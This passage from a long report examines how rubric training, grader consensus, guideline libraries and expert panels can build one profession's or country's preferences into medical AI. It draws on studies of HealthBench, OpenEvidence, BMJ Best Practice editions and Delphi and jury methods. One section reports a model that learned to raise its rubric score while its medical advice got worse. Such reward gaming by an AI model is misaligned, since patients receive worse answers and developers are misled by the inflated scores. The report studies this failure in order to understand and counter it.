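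Some of that spread may be due to chance, because the researchers report repeated training runs only for a separate science test. They also trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so little besides the short training limited how far the grader's preferences could shift the model.

Their remedy uses two graders, each rating every answer from 1 to 5, and gives more weight to confident ratings. If the two ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the program replaces that answer's score with the batch average. This sets the answer's advantage to zero, so it does not affect training, but other answers to the same question still do. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as graders, the filter raised the score from 33.0% to 36.4%.

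The filter would do little to protect a minority tradition, because both graders use the same rubric. If the rubric gives points for recommending CBT first, both will mark down a psychodynamic answer, and the filter won't remove the penalty. The filter mostly caught differences in strictness. In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, it removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those.

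One of the removed answers did involve a real ethical dispute, over whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential criterion required the answer to state that the refusal should stand, but the model's answer was that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 only because it overlooked the rubric, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

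The filter would work differently if the graders represented two schools, each with its own rubric. It would remove answers recommending only CBT or only psychodynamic therapy, because the graders would disagree about them. Answers that both schools accepted, perhaps because they described both therapies, would remain, and training could make them more likely. If the model wrote no such answers, training would leave its original preference between the therapies largely unchanged, including any bias from its training texts.

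Liu and colleagues also warn that the filter may discard an answer because one grader correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed. A developer who used it with clinicians would need to read the discarded answers, since some would show a dispute between schools of thought and others would contain a dangerous mistake.

### Consensus between models

"Consensus" can also mean that several models agree. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model grouped the proposals by meaning and kept a criterion only if all three models had proposed it. This left 49,046 criteria for 5,166 questions, plus two general criteria applied to every question.

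The method removed many poor criteria. Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, each judged 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. A small general-purpose model trained on the agreed criteria scored 32.7% on the hardest HealthBench questions, while versions trained on a single model's criteria scored 23.6% to 26.0%.

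The experts rated only the criteria that survived for a sample of 17 questions, so their ratings don't show what the method discarded. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the three models may share an error and that requiring unanimity can exclude useful criteria. If each model independently had a 95% chance of proposing a criterion about CBT and a 50% chance of proposing one about psychodynamic therapy, the CBT criterion would survive 86% of the time and the psychodynamic one 12.5%. Requiring unanimity would widen a lead of about two to one to nearly seven to one, even though no model had marked psychodynamic therapy as wrong.

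The full method also uses a scoring rule that could penalise alternatives more heavily. An answer earns +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, and "wrong" includes substituting something else for what the criterion asks for. It makes sense to penalise a false claim more than an omission. But if the criterion is "recommends CBT", a grader could treat psychodynamic therapy as a substitution, and this defensible alternative would then score worse than no recommendation.

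### Higher scores and worse answers

Rubric training can also fail when every criterion is reasonable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that after a small general-purpose model was trained on medical rubrics that added up points, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1. However, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user.

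A model assigned both scores, so this is not direct evidence of harm to patients. However, two graders from different companies, using no rubric, also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers attribute the decline to scoring by adding up points, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. Before training, they edited the model's answers to see how the rubric score would change. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training a version whose answers were 42% shorter hardly helped.

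Adding scoring criteria is an obvious but limited remedy for inherited bias. A developer who noticed a model's preference for CBT might add a criterion for mentioning psychodynamic therapy, but the model could earn those points by naming the therapy at the end of a long answer, without telling the patient what it involves or whom it might suit.

The researchers got better results when they grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. Grouping the same criteria raised the score on the physicians' separate criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, still far below the untrained model's. But grouping also gives a partisan criterion more influence on the score. If "recommends CBT first" shared a group with the criterion about how long treatment takes, Reply B would lose the points for both, and its score would fall from 0.58 to 0.42.

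### When one school writes both the training rubric and the test

The researchers detected the decline because they tested the model on criteria different from those rewarded in training. Testing becomes circular when the people who wrote the training criteria, or others who share their outlook, also write the test. If the psychiatrist's rubric in the invented example above is also used as the test, a model that always gives Reply A scores 92% and one that gives each reply half the time scores 75%, so the more one-sided model looks better. A test that accepted either therapy as a first choice would score the two models equally.

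Testing on held-out questions, the usual safeguard, shows whether a model has merely memorised answers, but it does not solve this problem because the same people's preferences shape both the training and test questions. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Models trained on rubrics generated from reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference. With the references, the models may have learned better medicine or the preferences of the physicians behind HealthBench, and this test cannot separate the two. Training with the team's main medical rubrics, which came from other question sets, also improved HealthBench scores, so circularity can't explain all of the method's success.

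Using the same model to grade both training and test answers can also make a test circular. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both as one of their training graders and to mark the HealthBench answers. When a model from another company marked the same answers, the score of the copy of their model trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, while the score of the copy trained with DeepSeek as grader fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%.

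A test from another country offers a partial check, because different people set its standard. For *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese alternative to HealthBench, 141 physicians helped build 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. The criteria draw on guidelines and local practice, and cover compliance with local regulations. The paper warns that the test would need to be checked again before use in another health system or language. A low score could therefore mean that an answer is poor or that it follows another country's practice. A developer would have to read the failed criteria to tell which.

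A test can apply a standard from a country other than its makers' own. In *GAPS* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues, a team from a Beijing hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group, built a lung cancer test around the American NCCN guideline. An AI agent wrote its 1,691 criteria from the guideline and related evidence. A system might do well on that test without knowing the local drugs that were missing from Watson's list when Chinese doctors tried Watson on lung cancer.

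Even doctors who work in the same country as the people who wrote a rubric may not meet most of its criteria. The *ClinConsensus* team asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria, probably in large part because busy doctors write briefly. The team used this result to set the level at which an answer starts to earn credit. Rewarding a model for every criterion during training would instead push it away from how those doctors answer, including where they had left something out on purpose.

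## Widening the sources and matching them to the place of use

Doctors in different countries can start from the same research and still write different guidelines. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, give the example of predicting which patients with osteoporosis are likely to break a bone. Specialists in the United States combine a bone density scan with FRAX, a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. Those in German-speaking countries use a tool that adds about 50 variables to bone density, sex and age. No trial can settle how much of a doctor's time a slightly better prediction is worth. Bui and colleagues attribute such differences to social and economic conditions and to preference, as well as to evidence.

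National guidelines sometimes differ on whether a patient should be offered a drug at all. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 4.5%. American guidelines recommend a statin for people aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated risk. NICE recommends routinely offering one only when the risk is 10% or higher. An AI system that learned mostly from American texts could therefore suggest a drug that a doctor in England would not normally offer her.

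### Two ways to change the sources

A developer who wants to correct this can change the texts used to train the model or the library the software searches to answer questions. New training texts affect the model's answers even when it has no source to consult. But further training is expensive and can have side effects. In the legal experiment described earlier, training on extra American court opinions made a model slightly worse at European legal terms.

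Using a new library doesn't change the model, so it is much cheaper and easier to undo. However, the model keeps its original bias, which can reappear whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### What a matching or mismatched library does

Bergamaschi and colleagues, nearly all at Google Research, measured the effect of changing the library. They used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors that has separate US and international editions on topics where recommendations differ. The model Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the two editions on 82 topics and identified substantive differences, such as the threshold for prescribing a drug. The researchers turned each difference into two patient cases, one set in the US and one elsewhere, and used the matching edition's recommendation as the correct answer for each.

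Seven of Google's lighter Gemini models wrote plans for the 731 pairs, using no source, web search, the matching edition or the other region's edition. The table shows the average share of plans that followed the correct recommendation. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages and changes.

| Source given to the model | US cases | International cases | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
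| None | about 69% | about 58% | 11.1 |
| Web search | about 69% | about 62% | about 6.5 |
| Matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |
| Other region's edition | below the starting level | below the starting level | – |

Unlike in the tests on employment and tax law, the prompts named the region, but the models' answers still tended towards American practice. Some answers referred to NHS pathways or 999 transfers but applied thresholds more typical of the United States. A British doctor could easily assume from these terms that the advice was British too.

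Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points, and the matching edition raised it by 18.9. The matching edition also improved the US answers, so it narrowed the gap between US and international scores only slightly more than web search did. The gap alone is a poor measure of success, because a developer could also close it by making the US answers worse.

All seven models fell below their starting level when they were given the other region's edition. Models tend to follow whichever text they receive, so a library can correct an inherited bias or impose one. A hospital in Manchester that bought a product with an American library might get more American advice than the same model would give with no library.

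An out-of-date library did similar damage. On 630 cases built around recent changes to US guidance, using the old edition lowered scores well below the starting level, while using the revised edition raised them by 15.0 points. A hospital that builds a good local library but doesn't keep it up to date will eventually do worse than if it had relied on the model alone, at least on the topics that have changed.

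These percentages don't describe how often models go wrong in ordinary practice, because the researchers built the cases around known disagreements. The correct answers also came from the edition that the models were reading, so the 18.9-point gain shows that models can follow a local text, but not that patients would do better. The researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to find the differences and to grade every model's answers, including its own. Physicians checked its grading on 200 cases and agreed exactly on 89%, but those cases all came from the US edition.

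The international edition is also a mix of national practices, combining American guidelines with British, European, Australasian and other guidance. Some of its topics are based mainly on British and European sources. This mix may be one reason the gap did not close.

### Finding the right page

A library that contains the right guideline helps only if the software finds it and the model applies the right part. On a separate set of 3,200 cases from the US edition, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five of 354 articles by title. Its choices included the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of questions where the diagnosis was not yet established. If a developer adds a neglected approach to the library under its own name, the software may retrieve it only for users who already know to ask for it.

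Longer texts also caused mistakes. When the researchers gave the model the correct article in full, 92.4% of its answers followed the recommendation, compared with 96.2% when they gave it only the relevant section. In one case, a patient with back pain and weakness in the foot needed a scan. With the full article, the model usually applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain and recommended delaying the scan.

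### How the advice reaches doctors

In another part of the study, nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 US-based cases, one doctor per case. They then saw a Gemini model's advice and could revise their plans. Agreement with the BMJ reference rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. On specialist cases, agreement doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. The doctors left 7.5% of their specialist plans unchanged, compared with 22.1% in ordinary clinic cases.

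The advice came from a model that had searched the web, and the BMJ text served only as the standard for scoring. The study had no comparison group of doctors who took a second look without the advice. The scoring also penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which rewards doctors for adding whatever the model lists. The doctors did not accept all of the advice. One rejected a suggestion to prescribe a thyroid hormone before tests had confirmed the diagnosis.

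Still, the study shows how readily doctors include a model's advice in their plans, particularly outside their own field. If the model had relied on another country's guidelines, doctors would probably have included those too.

Doctors often use such tools for these unfamiliar questions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in the medical journal JAMA, reports that more than 950,000 American clinicians put 271 million questions to the medical search tool OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions were about treatment, and between 35% and 88%, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, but the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the share of questions outside the doctor's field.

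### How OpenEvidence selects its sources

OpenEvidence publishes only a partial account of how its software chooses what to cite. Its *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes labels that appear beside references, a feature the company dates to August 2023. "Highly Relevant" means the company's proprietary search method found the source directly usable for the question. "Top Journal" means the source appeared in a highly regarded journal such as The Lancet, and "New Research" means it is less than a year old.

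These are sensible signs of quality, but none of them shows whether a source suits the doctor's country or which professional tradition produced it. An approach whose literature is old, or mostly in French or Spanish, will earn the last two labels less often. In an independent check, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the answers to 150 questions. They confirmed no invented references and, as expected, most of the sources were recent and high-impact. They did not test whether the sources supported the answers.

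Contracts also affect which sources the software can use. OpenEvidence advertises agreements with JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine, both American. More recent deals have widened the range: *The Global Initiative for Asthma and OpenEvidence Partner to Deliver Asthma Strategy* (2026) announced the addition of asthma guidance from GINA, an international body, and *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) covers content from a large European publisher. Doctors can't tell from the announcements how often the software uses the new material instead of the older sources.

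In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) introduced EvidenceGrade, which shows the strength of the evidence behind an answer. According to Fierce Healthcare, it builds on GRADE, a widely used framework for rating medical evidence. This should help doctors spot weak evidence, but a high grade for CBT doesn't mean therapies with fewer trials work less well.

Outsiders can have trouble checking which sources a product uses. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes a librarian who could not assess the product's sources or search because she lacked the identification number that American clinicians have. By contrast, EBSCO's *Content Sources* links to lists of the journals and guideline organisations behind DynaMed, a comparable reference work that cites more than 3,300 journals and 200 such organisations. A hospital can at least check those lists for its own country's guideline bodies.

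OpenEvidence is also trying to adapt its product to Rwanda, where resources are scarce. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* describes a pilot in which clinicians flag answers that do not suit local conditions. Their feedback could reveal problems that no list of journals would, such as a recommended test that no nearby laboratory offers. Doctors in the UK and the EU have less chance to give such feedback. The company ended access there in April 2026, citing regulatory uncertainty, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*.

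### Advice that is easy to defend

Even a local, current and well-cited guideline can lead to the wrong advice for a particular patient. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that citing guidelines can make an answer "merely defensible rather than accurate". They start from American malpractice law, under which following a guideline may help to protect a doctor who is sued, but departing from one does not by itself show negligence. A guideline sets a general professional standard, and its authors do not claim to have found the best treatment for every patient.

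Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet, low potassium and trouble keeping up with her pills. Her physician realised that diltiazem was causing the swelling, and that the furosemide she took for the swelling was lowering her potassium. The physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the treatment succeeded. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, its "guideline-directed" answer was to increase the furosemide and add more drugs. Two versions of ChatGPT for clinicians also missed the chain of side effects.

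One case, chosen to make a point, can't show how often this happens. It also illustrates poor reasoning more than inherited bias, since no school of cardiology favours treating side effects as new diseases. But the legal argument applies to disputes between traditions. If two treatments are equally good and a guideline supports only one, a company that worries about lawsuits has a reason to recommend that one.

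Experts may make the same choice when they write tests. Kaul and Khurshid analysed HealthBench Professional, a test built from clinicians' conversations with chatbots, and traced about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions directly to a guideline or a similar authority. Large studies of actual care have found that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that shortfall is ignorance or outdated training, and some is good judgement about a particular patient, but a test built from guidelines counts both as failures.

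Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment. They found such data only in small models built from health records, not in the large medical language models they reviewed. Outcome data could support an approach that guideline committees have overlooked. But doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, so raw records can make a good treatment for severe cases look harmful. Until someone solves that problem for a given question, a guideline based on randomised trials will often be the safer source.

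### Changing the training texts

Large AI companies rarely publish their training mixes, so researchers have to infer them. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale with a test called CPGBench. They collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and had a model write a conversation around each of 32,155 recommendations. They then tested whether eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 could identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from.

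The models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 3.6% to 29.7%. Most did best on guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and the World Health Organization. Four models, including GPT-4o, could not name any guideline from a smaller European society for digestive disorders. A doctor who asks a model who issued a recommendation may therefore get a wrong answer, even if the model has recognised the recommendation itself.

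GPT-5 named more guidelines than the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for most places, but not for mainland China. This may be because the Chinese developers trained their models on more Chinese medical text. The evidence is only suggestive, because the test contained relatively few mainland guidelines and the models differ in many other ways.

A model can also name a guideline without following it. In a second test, the researchers stopped each conversation just before the clinician gave the recommendation and checked whether the model's next reply agreed with it. GPT-5 agreed most often, at 63.2%. DeepSeek-R1 spotted more recommendations than GPT-5 (89.6% against 79.5%) but followed only 50.0%. Adding a country's guidelines to the training data may therefore teach a model to recognise local practice without making it recommend that practice.

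Translated material does little to widen the sources. Bui and colleagues describe two medical question sets that extend a Spanish licensing exam into four languages but keep the Spanish physicians' answers, and a Japanese set that takes its correct answers from English. A developer who trained on such sets would gain three or four languages but still have only one country's medicine. Locally written material is better for this purpose. One multilingual collection they also discuss uses local sources for four of its languages, but translates an English exam into Hindi and Arabic.

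The test can then hide any improvement from local material. Bui and colleagues cite a study of a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health. Under HealthBench's criteria, the chatbot lost marks for dietary advice that suited India but did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and for breastfeeding advice that omitted US federal law. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that local knowledge made the chatbot worse.

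### BenCao, a system for one tradition

Another option is to build a separate system for a neglected tradition. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for Chinese medicine in *BenCao*, without retraining a model. They gave ChatGPT a library of more than 1,000 classical and modern texts and instructed it to act as a senior physician of Chinese medicine. They also told it which texts to consult, such as the ancient *Huangdi Neijing* for basic theory and an atlas for the tongue. Three licensed practitioners, each with more than ten years' experience, criticised its answers, and the team refined its behaviour in response.

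BenCao correctly identified 82.2% of herbs, compared with 77.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the test. It scored 63.4% on sorting people into the body types used in Chinese medicine, compared with 57.9% for Qwen3. These are useful but modest gains over general models that are now well out of date. BenCao could also use a separate program for classifying tongue images and a database of Chinese medicine. The developers did not test it without each part, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the library.

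The clearest advantage is that BenCao's leaning towards Chinese medicine is deliberate and visible, so users know what they are choosing. Its developers also barred it from diagnosing or prescribing, and it must tell users to see a professional if symptoms persist.

A system like this can still inherit a bias within its own tradition. Chinese medicine has rival schools, and directing every question about theory to one classic text favours the physicians who give that text most weight. The three practitioners' preferences could have the same effect.

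Other teams have retrained models on Chinese medical texts. BianCang, for example, was trained on hospital records as well as books and improved at diagnosis, though the BenCao team considers it weak in complicated consultations. Retraining puts the knowledge into the model itself, but it ties developers to the model they started with. BenCao's developers could move its library to a better general model as soon as one appeared. That is a considerable advantage, given how poorly three of the four specialised models did against physicians in the earlier comparison.

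### When added texts leave the default answer unchanged

A system that serves everyone presents a harder problem, because a wider corpus may change the information a model learns without changing its default answer. In the earlier example, 700 passages in the corpus recommend CBT. If the other 300 recommend psychodynamic therapy and a developer adds 300 more of these, CBT's share falls from 70% to 54%, but a model that always gives the most likely answer will still suggest CBT. It would switch only after the developer had added more than 400 passages in total, and then it would suggest psychodynamic therapy every time.

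Later training can also undo the change. With the psychiatrists' 60/40 split and β at 0.1, preference training would raise a model that started at 54% for CBT to 98.5%, and one that started at 70% to 99.3%. Doubling the literature on psychodynamic therapy would then have changed less than one answer in a hundred. Anyone who widens a training corpus should therefore measure the default answer again after the last stage of training.

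Adding to a library has a similar limit. If one in ten equally relevant passages in a library concerns psychodynamic therapy and the software picks five at random, 59% of searches will return none of them. Doubling the share to one in five still leaves 33% of searches with none. Real software ranks passages by how well they match the question, so an approach with its own vocabulary may appear even less often than it would by chance. Mixed collections can also contain less variety than their size suggests, as with the multilingual legal corpus.

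A model that knows a tradition may still not use it, even when the question calls for it, as the test of Tibetan medicine showed. Bui and colleagues cite a similar finding from Africa, where medical models defaulted to Western treatments when the local health system would have prescribed something else.

Selecting the library by place before searching it for relevance avoids some of these problems, because a British guideline is then ranked only against other British sources. Bergamaschi and colleagues also call for search systems that give priority to current sources from the right jurisdiction. But this works only if the place is known, and a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca, as Bui and colleagues point out.

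Professionals also disagree about how far answers should vary. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or adapt to culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Medical professionals in the United States leaned slightly towards adaptation, but those in Germany and Spain did not. Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested which policy is better for patients.

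How a drug works is the same everywhere, but the age at which screening starts may reasonably differ between countries. When the answer depends on the country, a hospital can set the country once for all its staff, but a public chatbot has to ask users which country they are in.

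## Using feedback from several experts

Improving the library does not change whose judgements train the model. Developers usually address this by recruiting more experts, but they also have to decide how to collect and combine the experts' judgements. A panel balanced between schools of therapy achieves little if the developer records only the majority's choice.

### Who gets a seat

If 20% of therapists practise psychodynamic therapy and a developer picks experts at random, a panel of three has a 48.8% chance of including at least one psychodynamic therapist (1 − 0.8³). The developer would need 14 experts to raise that chance above 95%. A tradition is also much more likely to have at least one expert on a panel than to hold a majority. The table adds a tradition that 40% of practitioners follow, and compares its chance of holding a majority with the chance that a panel answers a plain factual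 question correctly.

| Seats | A 20% tradition has at least one seat | A 40% tradition holds the majority | The majority is right, if each expert is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 35.2% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 31.7% | 94.2% |
| 11 | 91.4% | 24.7% | 98.8% |

Larger panels filter out individual experts' mistakes, but they filter out the minority's view in the same way. To avoid both problems, a developer has to assign panel seats by tradition and count each tradition's votes separately.

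Medicine has a long-standing model for using the judgement of several experts. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes the panels that RAND, an American research organisation, uses to judge when a treatment is appropriate. Each has five academics and four practising clinicians, chosen so that no specialty dominates. When researchers had a mixed panel and an all-specialist panel judge spinal manipulation for back pain, clinicians who used the procedure rated it appropriate for more conditions than those who did not. They may have had a better understanding of when it helps, but they also had an interest in its use.

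Panel seats can be divided equally between schools or in proportion to each school's share of the profession. Proportional seats show what a typical practitioner would say, while equal seats show more clearly what each school would say, which is more useful for finding defensible alternatives. Either way, someone must first decide which traditions have enough competent support to qualify, and conversion therapy would not. Each school also needs at least two members, because one expert's habits are a poor guide to a whole tradition. The 11 Glasgow consultants all worked at one hospital, yet their ratings produced very different models.

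Asking the same few people for more feedback is no substitute for asking more people. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on how much a reward model's measured error can differ from its true error across a population. The bound approaches zero as the number of raters grows, but not if the same raters only judge more examples.

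Suppose half of all psychiatrists pick the CBT reply 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. Ten psychiatrists chosen at random, judging 100 pairs of replies each, would typically misjudge the profession's overall preference by about 13 percentage points. If they judged 1,000 pairs each, the error would still be about 13 points. A hundred psychiatrists judging ten pairs each would cut it to about 4 points. Ten psychiatrists judging 100 pairs each, with five chosen from each group, would cut it to about 1 point, provided the developer knew which group each psychiatrist belonged to.

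### Discussing cases until everyone agrees

The strongest evidence for having experts discuss their disagreements comes from eye disease. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to grade photographs for damage caused by diabetes. The specialists first graded alone, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a grade. Judged by those final grades, individual specialists had caught 74.4% to 82.1% of the moderate or worse cases, and a majority vote of the three would have caught 88.1%.

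The reasons for disagreement matter more here than the percentages. Three general ophthalmologists had also graded the photographs, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' agreed grade in 193 cases. The most common causes were overlooked microaneurysms (36%), which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and marks that came from the camera rather than the eye (20%). A colleague can correct such errors by pointing at the picture. But the retina specialists also disagreed about the boundaries between grades, because the official definitions were not precise enough. They settled this by agreeing on more precise definitions than doctors normally use.

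Therapists discussing which treatment to try first for moderate depression have no photograph to check their answers against. If they must agree, the most confident or senior member may prevail. Coulter and colleagues warn that dominant members can bias consensus panels like those the US National Institutes of Health began to run in 1977, which met behind closed doors until they had a joint statement. They add that the result is often the "lowest common denominator". A developer can still use discussion to catch errors, but should save each expert's original judgement and record any disagreements that remain.

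### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to provide the benefits of discussion without letting a few people dominate. Each expert rates every item alone. The organiser sends back a summary without names, and the experts then rate the items again. According to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what clinical trials should measure, anonymity avoids the influence of dominant individuals, but researchers still don't know the best number of panels or rounds.

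RAND's own panels use a variant in which members rate a treatment from 1 to 9, meet to discuss the spread of ratings, and rate it again. They do not have to agree. Under one of RAND's rules, the panel is in disagreement if at least one rating falls between 1 and 3 and another between 7 and 9. Suppose nine clinicians rate psychodynamic therapy as a first treatment, giving it three 8s, four 7s and two 2s. The median is 7, which on its own would make the treatment "appropriate" and hide the two objectors. Under RAND's rule, the panel would be in disagreement. Some versions first discard the most extreme rating, so it would take at least two dissenters to produce a disagreement.

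The feedback experts see between rounds also affects the outcome. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) tested this in three Delphi surveys of patients and health professionals, reported in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*. In two surveys, participants chose outcomes for surgical trials to measure, and in the third they chose the information patients should receive before an operation. After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned people to see scores from their own group only or from both groups separately. Patients and professionals who saw only their own group's scores agreed on 65% to 82% of the decisions about which items to keep, compared with 74% to 94% for those who saw both groups' scores.

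Brookes and colleagues point out that the usual practice of giving everybody one average would have hidden the differences between the groups. Showing CBT and psychodynamic therapists each group's scores separately would let both see where they differ. But higher agreement doesn't prove that the decisions are better, because these questions had no correct answer. A developer looking for defensible alternatives should keep the first-round scores, which the experts gave before they knew what their colleagues thought.

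Asking dissenters for their reasons also preserves useful information. In *Consensus Statements Among European Sleep Surgery Experts on Tongue, Hypopharynx, and Supraglottis*, 12 surgeons checked in the last round whether they were in the minority and, if so, explained why. The paper suggests that this may have increased consensus. If it did, the surgeons may have thought harder or felt pressure to conform. The threshold for consensus was 80%, so a statement could pass with two of the 12 surgeons disagreeing.

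### Letting raters accept several answers

In the usual comparison, a psychiatrist has to pick CBT or psychodynamic therapy even if she thinks both are fine. A developer could instead ask her which replies are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried this with 20 Malaysian lay people and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three AI answers to each prompt, and each person could accept any number of them. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

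For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three raters accepted more than one answer. Picking a single winner would have discarded the other acceptable answers. The choice of winner was also often arbitrary, since 44 prompts had a tie for first place. One set of answers won only 14 prompts but had majority support in 73.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that prompts have several good answers. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted answer. Chua and colleagues checked for careless acceptance and found that people who accepted more answers were no more likely to choose unpopular ones, but random acceptance would produce that result too. Participants' written reasons for each verdict are better evidence that they were paying attention.

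The format is still worth trying with clinicians, because it lets them distinguish "I would not do this" from "this is wrong", which an ordinary comparison does not. Some of the answers should contain known errors, so the developer can tell whether a psychiatrist who accepts nearly everything is open-minded or inattentive. The question also needs to be worded strictly, because many therapists would accept psychodynamic therapy as a possible treatment but not as a first treatment.

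### Averages, votes and one model per expert

Averaging and majority voting are the simplest ways to combine judgements, but both discard who said what. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that voting can also make the training data inconsistent. If a profession splits 60/40 and a different random trio judges each item, two nearly identical replies will get opposite majority labels 46% of the time.

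The alternative is to train a model to predict each expert separately. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) did this in *Who Said What* with eye specialists and final-year trainees, who had graded over 126,000 photographs for diabetic damage. A single network processed the images. It had a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, which predicted that doctor's grade, and a 31st output for the remaining doctors combined. For a new photograph, the software predicted all 31 grades and averaged them.

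The standard method, training one output on the doctors' average opinion, chose the wrong one of five grades for 23.83% of test images. Training a separate output for each doctor cut this to 21.86%, and learning how much weight to give each doctor cut it to 20.58%. This is the best evidence that modelling experts separately can improve a medical system. The test was demanding because three retina specialists had agreed on the correct grades through discussion.

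The same method might not protect a minority tradition. Its last step still combines the separate predictions into one answer, and the software learned how much weight to give each doctor by trying to match what other doctors had said about each image. On a disputed treatment, that would tend to favour doctors whose answers predict the majority's well. A developer interested in traditions would skip the last step and read the separate predictions.

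Training a separate model for each expert also takes a lot of data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree and models each group. On subjective language tasks, this worked better than a majority vote or a model per rater, and it used fewer resources than the latter. With clinicians, the groups might match schools of therapy or reflect something else, such as how strictly people rate.

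### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user decide whose judgement to simulate. Its system learns to predict how each rater would score a new item, using the item's text, the rater's past scores and the groups the rater belongs to. The user then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats at random from matching raters, predicts each juror's score and takes the average. It repeats this for 100 juries and reports the median result, along with the individual jurors' predicted scores.

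The raters were ordinary people who had scored social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The system's predictions of an individual's score were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same score for everyone. When 16 online moderators designed their own juries, an average of 13.6% of decisions changed. This shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

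A clinic could use the same design to assemble a jury of four CBT therapists, four psychodynamic therapists and four humanistic therapists, provided the developer had recorded each rater's training. Gordon and colleagues suggest medical uses but did not test any. Their software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. If replacing one juror is enough, the decision depended heavily on who was on the jury.

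Group membership predicted people's scores only modestly. A version given raters' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81 points, achieving less than a third of the full improvement. Professional training may predict clinical judgements better than race or politics predicts views on toxic comments, but a developer would have to check this before treating one psychoanalyst's feedback as representative of psychoanalysts.

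### Raising the worst-served group

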